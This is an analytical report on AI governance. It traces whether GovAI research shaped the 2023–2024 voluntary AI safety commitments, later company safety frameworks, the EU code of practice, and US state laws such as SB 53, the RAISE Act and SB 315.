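By autumn 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term means building barriers that protect a company from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the companies' sincerity.

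The suspicion is reasonable, since a pause could protect the leading companies from newer ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks. The lawyer Evan Miller took a milder view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing legal routes already leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

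A narrower bill was also before Congress. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reported that Senators Banks and Schiff had backed it in July and that it would exempt AI companies when they share information about threats. As described, the bill would protect the warning in step 3 of Alaga and Schuett's scheme but not the joint halt that follows.

The private lawsuits that Felstead had warned about began before any formal pause existed. *The Buist lawsuit* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September over an alleged pact to slow development. The commentary, which Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT, describes harm to consumers as the hardest part to prove. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking experts whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection or fits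 within existing law.

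## Tracing the research into the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

Several practices that GovAI researchers recommended, including outside testing and pausing, also appear in promises that AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024. The research may have influenced those promises, but companies could also have promised what they were already doing, and GovAI was not the only group advising governments.

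### What would show influence

Five kinds of evidence could link a paper to an official text, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | The two texts may share a source | People in a small field use the same terms |
| Right order in time | Influence was possible | Most earlier papers had no effect |
| Citation | The drafters knew the work | They may have used it for a minor point |
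| An author in the drafting | Somebody could put the idea in directly | That person may have worked on another part |
| A drafter's testimony | The idea came from a particular place | Memories are unreliable, and people like to share or claim credit |

Comparing dates is most useful for ruling out influence, since a published paper can't have shaped an older text. As evidence of influence, an acknowledgement falls between a citation and a role in the drafting. It proves contact, but usually not which ideas came from whom.

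There are three other possible explanations: companies may already have followed the practice, another group may have proposed it, or the researchers and the drafters may both have borrowed it from an older field. Banks, for example, were checking their customers' identities long before "know your customer" (KYC) checks reached AI policy. Red teaming has a similar history in security. After a public red-teaming event in August 2023, White House official Alan Mislove described outside red teaming as established in cybersecurity but not yet common for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House Official Says External Red-Team Assessments of LLMs Could Improve AI*.

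The best sign of GovAI's influence would therefore be an official text that included a practice soon after GovAI proposed it, if no company already followed the practice and nobody else had suggested it.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023):

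1. Red-team models, using both staff and outsiders.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated images and sound.
6. Publish what models can and can't do.
7. Research social risks, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

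Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined on 12 September, bringing the total to 15 companies (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

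The text has no references or acknowledgements. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the accompanying fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet lists 20 governments that the administration had consulted about the commitments, but names no research organisation that took part.

The commitments were also vague on the questions that GovAI researchers had studied most closely. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on GovAI's blog, Ee and O'Brien (2023) noted that the companies had not explained how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights, or how red-team results would affect a release. Both also worked on "Deployment corrections" at IAPS. In PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the Associated Press added that the commitments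 did not detail who would audit the technology.

### Whether the 2023 survey shaped the White House text

Schuett and colleagues published their survey about ten weeks before the July announcement, so it could have influenced the commitments. Five of the eight commitments have close counterparts among the survey's 50 statements: outside red teaming, sharing security information, protecting weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and publishing the results of safety assessments. The other three, on AI-generated content, research on societal risks, and beneficial uses, have no close counterparts.

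The survey's list partly recorded existing or planned practice, so five matches out of eight are less impressive than they may look. OpenAI had announced a bug bounty shortly before the survey came out. In *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), the law firm WilmerHale called red teaming "a practice in which many AI companies already engage". Some of the commitments also built on earlier commitments about testing, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Companies Commit to White House's Call for Secure and Trusted AI*.

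Mislove's remark suggests that the promise of *outside* red teaming did go beyond what most companies were doing. That makes the promise more valuable, but it isn't evidence that the survey led to it, because the leading companies had already brought in outsiders. OpenAI, for example, had commissioned the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to test GPT-4 before its release.

The survey responses can't settle the question either. About half came from staff at AGI labs, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic both signed in July. If an employee endorsed a practice in May and the employer promised it in July, the survey might have helped persuade the company, or the employee might equally have been describing what the company already favoured.

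The White House was also acting before the survey had results. Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of leading AI companies to a meeting on 4 May, four days before the survey closed. WilmerHale considered the red-teaming commitment consistent with the White House's statements that month. Schuett and colleagues mention the meeting in their paper and suggest that regulators use their findings, so they were responding to the White House as well as hoping to inform it.

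A more useful test is to look for practices that no company was known to follow. Schuett and colleagues had found no public sign that companies had chief risk officers, board risk committees, internal audit teams or emergency response plans, or that they assessed risks before training. The White House text includes none of these practices, nor does it include pausing.

Some invented numbers show why this matters more than the five matches. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that the survey influenced the text. Red teaming would probably have been in the text anyway, so its probability might be 95% without influence and 99% with it. Finding it there raises the reader's estimate only to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95), or 51%. If a promise to appoint chief risk officers had a 2% probability without influence and 20% with it, finding that promise would have raised the estimate from 50% to 91%.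 Its absence lowers the estimate to 45%.

The missing practices are only weak evidence against influence, because companies may refuse the burdensome items on any list. GovAI researchers could also have advised US officials privately. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), which also covers early 2024, mentions meetings with policymakers in Washington and written advice on national AI priorities and accountability. It does not link either to the July commitments.

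Alaga and Schuett's paper on coordinated pausing, O'Brien and colleagues' on deployment corrections, and Anderljung and colleagues' on external scrutiny date from September 2023 or later, too late to have shaped the July text. The companies that joined in September accepted the same eight commitments, so these papers did not change the text then either. The researchers may have discussed their ideas earlier, and the survey paper mentions coordinated pausing, but none of the ideas specific to these papers appears in the White House text.

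### GovAI's part in the UK paper of October 2023

GovAI's influence is easier to find in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley summit. The government called the paper a "potential menu" for companies and said it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of practices, so the paper is not a commitment.

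The menu has nine parts. Six cover areas where many leading companies had made commitments in July, such as red teaming and securing model weights. The other three are "responsible capability scaling", monitoring for misuse, and checks on training data. They are much more detailed than anything in the White House text.

GovAI is listed in the acknowledgements with ARC, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND and several others, for contributions such as commenting on drafts and suggesting practices. GovAI also reports that in this period it wrote memos for UK policymakers and lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister had asked companies for their safety policies before the summit. GovAI therefore had access to the relevant department, but neither source identifies the documents its seconded staff worked on.

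*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), with Anderljung as first author, is the only GovAI-led work cited in the paper's seven footnotes. The government cites it to support the point that some training data can make a model's dangerous abilities worse. The citation shows that the drafters knew GovAI's work, but the point does not concern any of the developer practices at issue.

The wording is more revealing. The advice on outside evaluators closely resembles the paper in which Anderljung and colleagues proposed the ASPIRE requirements:

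| Subject | UK paper, October 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Dangerous capabilities, controllability, social harms and security | Capabilities, controllability and impacts |
| How much testing to do | In proportion to risk, judged by capabilities, novelty, areas of use and number of people affected | In proportion to risk, judged by the same four factors |
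| What evaluators need | Fine-tuning, versions without safety measures, and families of related models | Fine-tuning, versions without safety training, and related models |

Two texts could easily share a general idea, such as testing riskier models more, but they are less likely to list the same four factors independently. The UK paper came out first, though, so the published version of the ASPIRE paper can't have been its source.

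GovAI staff may have given the government ideas that they were already writing up, ASPIRE may have borrowed from the government's text, or both may have drawn on an earlier text. The first explanation is plausible because the government thanked GovAI for suggesting practices, and researchers usually finish a workshop paper some time before it appears. But an early draft of either text would be much better evidence than the similarity alone.

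Unlike the White House text, the UK paper includes practices for which Schuett and colleagues had found no public evidence at any company in May, such as assessing risks before training and preparing to withdraw a model in an emergency. It also suggests periodic dry runs, much as the survey's statement on emergency plans had called for practising those plans.

GovAI may not have been the only source. The UK paper's advice on testing before and during training matches the advice of Shevlane and colleagues, in work led by Google DeepMind. The government also showed its draft to the companies that were about to publish safety policies.

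"Deployment corrections" is another possible source. O'Brien and colleagues published it four weeks before the UK paper, and both papers advise companies to decide who can approve a withdrawal and to warn customers that one may happen. IAPS isn't among the organisations thanked, but O'Brien was also affiliated with GovAI. Four weeks is a short time for a paper to affect a government text. The UK government had asked companies for their policies in nine areas before the summit, and it made that request in September. If the request already listed all nine, the outline of the UK paper was settled before or around the time "Deployment corrections" appeared.

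### The competing claim of ARC Evals

Responsible capability scaling was the most important addition to the July commitments. It is the UK's version of a safety framework, in which developers set thresholds in advance and prepare to pause if their safeguards aren't ready.

One of the survey's 50 statements is about pausing when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but none calls for setting thresholds in advance. Koessler and colleagues' paper on risk thresholds came out in 2024, after the UK paper. GovAI's published work is therefore an unlikely source for the complete idea.

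ARC Evals, the evaluation team at ARC that later became METR, has a better claim to the idea. METR says that it came up with the idea and that the first pilot came the month before the UK paper. The UK's term is also close to the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and ARC had been working on its own testing standard since at least May.

The UK government thanked ARC alongside GovAI, and ARC also had its own contacts with the government. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, was one of eight expert reviewers of the government's companion discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). Reviewers only provided comments, so this shows that ARC had access to the government, but not that it helped write the paper. The acknowledgement of GovAI is likewise evidence only of access.

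METR's account of its own role warrants caution, like any organisation's claim about its impact, but companies' conduct supports it. When the UK paper came out, the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible capability scaling as a new framework that several companies were already putting into action. The drafters could have learned of the idea from ARC, from a company that had adopted it, or from GovAI staff who knew about both.

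Parts of the idea are older than any of these groups. According to the UK paper, many industries use criteria for acceptable risk, such as reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". ARC adapted this approach to AI by linking tests of a model's abilities to safeguards and a possible halt. GovAI could have helped refine the UK version, for example by suggesting lower warning thresholds that a model would reach first, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

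### Testing arrangements at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, at the Bletchley summit, ten countries and the European Union discussed safety testing with leading AI companies. The countries included the US, the UK, France and Japan, but not China. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that the risks of new frontier models should be assessed rigorously before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outside evaluations took place. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), to hire the staff and develop the methods for this work.

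In the statement, no company explicitly promises to hand over a model. Companies did agree at the summit to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). However, Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of the four major developers had not yet provided the agreed access.

Testing before release was already in the survey and the White House commitments, and OpenAI had tried it with GPT-4. Bletchley's main addition was to make governments responsible for some of the outside testing, which the UK government described as a move away from leaving safety solely to the companies. This idea is not among the survey's 50 statements. The closest are that companies should notify a government before deployment or register large training runs.

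GovAI published a post on what the summit should try to accomplish and spoke at the event. This let it share its views but does not show that it suggested the testing arrangements.

People also moved between the research and the institutions that governments consulted. Chris Meserole answered the 2023 survey while at the Brookings Institution. By November he was executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, and Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted him calling for clear standards and best practices. Other named respondents worked at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, both of which the UK government thanked for help with its paper. In such a small field, an idea can reach officials through personal contacts without anyone reading the paper.

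### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The 16 original signatories were:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- **Elsewhere:** Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai

The UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025.

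The full text, copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asks each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how the company will keep risks below them. Companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below the thresholds.

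Much of this text is clearly drawn from the earlier government documents. A passage on "current best practices" repeats all eight White House commitments in the same order, often in the same words. Both texts, for example, include the phrase "insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The definition of frontier AI is almost identical to the one in the UK paper.

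The new Seoul promises also resemble the UK paper. Under both, a company should assess the risk that remains after it adds safeguards, consult governments about thresholds and make it possible to tell when a model has crossed one. The UK government published the paper and helped to announce the promises, so this link is much stronger than any direct link between the promises and a GovAI paper.

GovAI may therefore have influenced Seoul indirectly, through the UK paper. But the Seoul text leaves out most of the advice that is closest to GovAI's work. It does not mention letting outside evaluators fine-tune a model, giving them versions without safeguards or allowing enough time for their tests. Companies need only consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and explain how, if at all, outsiders take part.

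The commitments kept risk assessment before training, also with the qualification "as appropriate". They strengthened thresholds and the promise to stop, but those ideas can more plausibly be traced to ARC than to the Centre. At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union also set themselves the aim of developing shared risk thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

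### The evidence for each practice

Apart from red teaming, only one of the seven practices below was clearly in the White House text and needed little change at Seoul. The UK paper added most of the others or made them much more specific.

| Practice | Research | Official wording | Strongest evidence of a link to GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teaming | Schuett and colleagues, May 2023 | White House, July 2023: "internal and external red-teaming"; Seoul, May 2024: the same | Right order in time, but leading companies already did it |
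| Capability evaluations | Shevlane and colleagues, and Schuett and colleagues, both May 2023 | White House, July 2023: attention to biological and cyber risks; UK government, October 2023: tests before, during and after training | UK thanks to GovAI, plus similar advice in a paper led by Google DeepMind |
| Audits | Mökander and colleagues, February 2023; Schuett and colleagues, May 2023 | UK government, October 2023: "independent audits" as one form of verification; Seoul, May 2024: outside evaluations "as appropriate" | UK thanks to GovAI, plus close similarity to the ASPIRE paper on evaluators |
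| Thresholds | Koessler and colleagues, 2024 | UK government, October 2023: "Pre-specify 'risk thresholds'"; Seoul, May 2024: levels at which risks are "intolerable" | UK thanks to GovAI, but its main paper came later and ARC has a better claim |
| Pausing | Schuett and colleagues, May 2023; Alaga and Schuett, September 2023 | UK government, October 2023: "Prepare to pause training runs"; Seoul, May 2024: "not to develop or deploy" | UK thanks to GovAI, for a company's own pause but not a joint one |
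| Response after release | Schuett and colleagues, May 2023; O'Brien and colleagues (IAPS), September 2023 | UK government, October 2023: "rapid rollback or withdrawal of models" | UK thanks to GovAI, plus similar advice in its survey |
| Controlled access | Shevlane, January 2022; Schuett and colleagues, May 2023 | UK government, October 2023: "tiered Know Your Customer (KYC) checks for API users" | UK thanks to GovAI, but OpenAI already controlled access and recommended KYC checks |

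The six mentions of thanks in the last column all come from one line in the UK paper's acknowledgements, so they count as a single piece of evidence. That line covers the whole paper, and GovAI may have commented on all six subjects or only one. The evidence of influence is strongest on outside evaluation, where the wording is also unusually close.

The row on pausing combines two different ideas. Under the UK and Seoul texts, a company should stop when its own model is too dangerous. Alaga and Schuett proposed that its competitors should stop as well, which the Seoul companies did not promise. The shared topic of pausing is not enough reason to credit Alaga and Schuett's paper for the Seoul commitment.

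Controlled access has the longest history. Shevlane's paper came out 21 months before the UK text, but OpenAI was already controlling access to GPT-3 when he wrote it, so the practice itself came from a company. His argument may have helped officials understand why access through an API matters.

### What GovAI claims

GovAI claims less impact than the table might suggest. It reports sharing the survey results widely with policymakers in the EU and UK. That means officials received the findings, not that they used them, and it is little evidence that the survey affected a text written in Washington.

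The secondments could be much stronger evidence, since someone inside the department could have proposed a practice, edited a draft or explained a paper to colleagues. But GovAI describes the work only as "implementation capacity", which could also mean organising meetings. A list of the documents the seconded staff worked on would be more informative than another comparison of the wording.

GovAI also reports that experts cited *Frontier AI Regulation* in testimony to both houses of Congress. These citations are easier to verify than private advice, but they were addressed to legislators and concern the case for regulation, not voluntary commitments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited the paper in his Senate testimony on 26 July 2023, five days after the companies made their White House commitments.

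GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that leading companies drew on its researchers' work and expertise for their voluntary safety frameworks. This claim concerns how companies carried out the Seoul commitments, not who wrote them. GovAI depends on donors and so has a reason to emphasise its influence, but "drew on" is a fairly modest description that allows for contributions from ARC, the companies' own staff and other advisers.

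## Tracing the research into company frameworks and law

The companies' safety frameworks are public, and some credit earlier work, so outsiders can check part of GovAI's claim to have contributed to them. They can also compare the frameworks with the laws that followed.

### How the frameworks began

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The version list in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* starts on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. All three companies therefore had a framework before they publicly promised to write one. GovAI's papers on risk thresholds, safety cases and grading safety frameworks date from 2024, so they could not have shaped Anthropic's or OpenAI's first version.

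Anthropic's first policy linked each level of capability to the safeguards it required. Google DeepMind's first policy covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. By July 2026 Anthropic was on its ninth version and Google DeepMind on its fourth.

The revisions weakened some security requirements and strengthened others. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. In April 2026 Google DeepMind adopted a stricter security standard for misuse risks, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

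OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026).

### What the latest versions require

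The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, both OpenAI documents and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | 2025: "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement; 2026: three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control | "Critical" levels for CBRN, cyber, manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for CBRN and for stealth |
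| Outside testing | "As appropriate" | 2025: "when available and feasible"; 2026: OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Outside experts "as needed" |
| Audits | Outside review of procedures about once a year | Outside audits of information security; OpenAI assesses the 2026 framework itself every year | Google DeepMind reviews the framework itself at least once a year |
| Internal deployment | Risk reports include internal models that add significant new risk | 2025: safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use at the High cyber level | Risk assessment before high-risk internal use, for AI research and misalignment |
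| After release | New risk report every three to six months | Incident response plan, and a check every six months on whether to update the model's safety report | Safety cases and safeguards updated after incidents |

The thresholds for biological weapons are very similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the High level at giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares the harm with a world without generative AI. Both companies leave competitors' models out of these baselines but may consider them later, when deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

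Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually specific. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency with which they use it each year, so the effective scale of training grows 9 times a year. At double speed, two years' growth would happen in one, and the scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

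The July revision added that a model does not cross this threshold if AI tools only make up for a slowdown. If progress without AI would have halved but AI kept it at its old speed, Anthropic would depend on AI for half its progress without having crossed the threshold. The company reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but the threshold would be a poor way to detect that a company was losing the ability to work without its models.

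No company firmly requires outside testing of every frontier model. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to demand a review. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 therefore probably went further than the policy required, and Anthropic could scale it back without breaking a promise.

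The three companies have all extended their frameworks to internal deployment, which few of them covered well at first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed that change in OpenAI's 2025 version, but criticised the sections on safeguards for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide, which leaves little to hold OpenAI to. Google DeepMind requires no extra safeguards against staff who misuse a model internally, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now.

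### What happened when the rules applied

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its policy in October 2024 and reported four small shortfalls. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and replaced some of the tests the policy named. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls posed more than minimal risk.

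The company then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. Its reasons were reasonable, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones and nobody knew how to calculate the margin reliably. But a company that writes its own rules can always relax a requirement it has missed, and readers then have to judge whether it did so because of what it had learned or to make compliance easier.

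In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements and continued the rest.

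OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it had proof and for telling the public the next day. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent and promised tests by government agencies and safety organisations. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework. Work could continue if the new controls met the Critical standard, but the announcement lists the controls without defining that standard.

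### Direct links to GovAI

The frameworks mostly credit sources other than GovAI. OpenAI's 2026 framework draws on "the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR", and its 2025 framework credits Anthropic for a type of report and Meta for some of the criteria OpenAI uses to decide which risks to track. Google DeepMind credits METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and the UK government's paper of October 2023. Neither company names GovAI in these credits, but the UK paper links GovAI indirectly to Google DeepMind's framework, because the government thanked GovAI for help with the paper.

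Google DeepMind has a stronger personal link to GovAI. The company's announcement *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) lists GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, as an author with Anca Dragan and Helen King. Dafoe had left GovAI before it published most of its papers on developer practices. His role is good evidence that someone with a GovAI background helped to shape, or at least present, the framework, but much weaker evidence that any particular GovAI paper influenced it.

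Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy came from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, partly because some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. Karnofsky knew GovAI's research, but he based his explanation on Anthropic's experience.

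GovAI says it advised AI companies on their safety policies in 2025, but it doesn't identify any company, draft or clause, so outsiders can't tell what the advice changed.

For several other practices, the only evidence of influence is resemblance. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it externally deploys a model that has reached a critical level, and Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. But safety cases come from older industries, and Anthropic was also borrowing from them in October 2024. Anthropic's yearly review of procedures closely resembles the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues described in May 2025, but Anthropic had already promised its review before the paper appeared, and the paper discussed that promise.

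### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that don't sign it must still obey the act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models.

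Signatories must write a safety framework, assess each model's risks and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached (METR reproduces the text). Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI's statement that it "may" seek outside input is weaker.

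The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

GovAI's influence is probably clearer in this code than in any other official text. Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel were vice-chairs of the working group on internal risk management and governance, chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The code calls on developers to divide responsibility for risk among overseers, managers, specialists who support and monitor them, and people who provide independent assurance. Its examples of suitable people and bodies include a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit.

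All three were in GovAI's 2023 survey but not in the White House commitments. The division of responsibility also closely follows the Three Lines Model, which Jonas Schuett had recommended to AI companies. So the code included practices that GovAI had proposed and companies had apparently not adopted, and a GovAI researcher helped lead the group responsible for the subject. This is much stronger evidence of GovAI's influence than there is for the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

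This is still not proof, because thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, nearly 1,000 participants could comment, and any of them could have taken the same model from banking. The rule on risk tiers is also hard to trace. It bases the tiers on capabilities and lets developers add estimates of risk, much as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had recommended, but Anderljung's group may not have written it.

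Judging by their publications, companies have followed only some of this part of the code. OpenAI gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk in the EU, but its framework mentions neither a chief risk officer nor an internal audit team. The code also led OpenAI to bring back a risk it had dropped. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its 2026 framework, written partly to comply with the code, includes "harmful manipulation". OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and has set no tiers for it.

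### Three American state laws and the Paris Call

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover thresholds, the use of outside assessors and risks from internal use. The developer can decide how much outside assessment to commission, but it must disclose its approach. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

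The words "comply with" make a company's own promises enforceable, which partly addresses the concern that frameworks are voluntary. They also give companies a reason to promise less in the enforceable document. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose.

OpenAI's rules on hacking show the consequences. The top cyber tier in its 2026 document has almost the same definition as the Critical level in the older Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas the 2026 document allows development to continue if OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable. The stricter commitment is in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did not designate as its framework under Californian law.

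The two documents also define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The law has therefore widened the range of harms OpenAI must consider, even though the document written for it is less strict about halting development.

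New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The short deadline helps warn others, but developers will often have to report an incident before they know its cause.

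Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028. GovAI researchers had recommended outside audits since early 2023, but so had many others, so the resemblance alone does not show that their papers influenced the Illinois law.

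Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This is plausible because the laws require a type of document that companies had been publishing since 2023. It suggests that METR's proposal influenced the American laws by first shaping company practice. GovAI may have contributed by advising companies, but its role in the American laws is much harder to trace than its role in the EU's rules.

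In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposes that federal law build on the state laws, which it says show an "emerging consensus". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the proposal would codify all three state laws at federal level, including the Illinois one, which was still pending at the time. This resembles the last step of Schuett and colleagues' 2023 model, in which standards become law, though the states legislated before anyone had settled the standards.

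The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, is much weaker than any of these rules:

| Document | When it applies | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Signatories need outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | The developer discloses how it uses outside assessors |
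| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No annual audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Paris Call | Signed November 2026, not binding | Outside testing "where appropriate" |

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. On outside testing, it adds almost nothing to the Seoul commitments from two and a half years earlier, which used the words "as appropriate".

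### How widely companies have adopted the practices

METR's December 2025 comparison gives the best overview of the wider group, although it predates Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest version. METR found 12 published frameworks, all of which include safeguards for deployed models. Eleven include security for model weights, nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven address how to elicit a model's full abilities during tests.

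All 12 also include some form of accountability, but METR counts intentions to set up internal and external oversight, even if the company has never hired an auditor.

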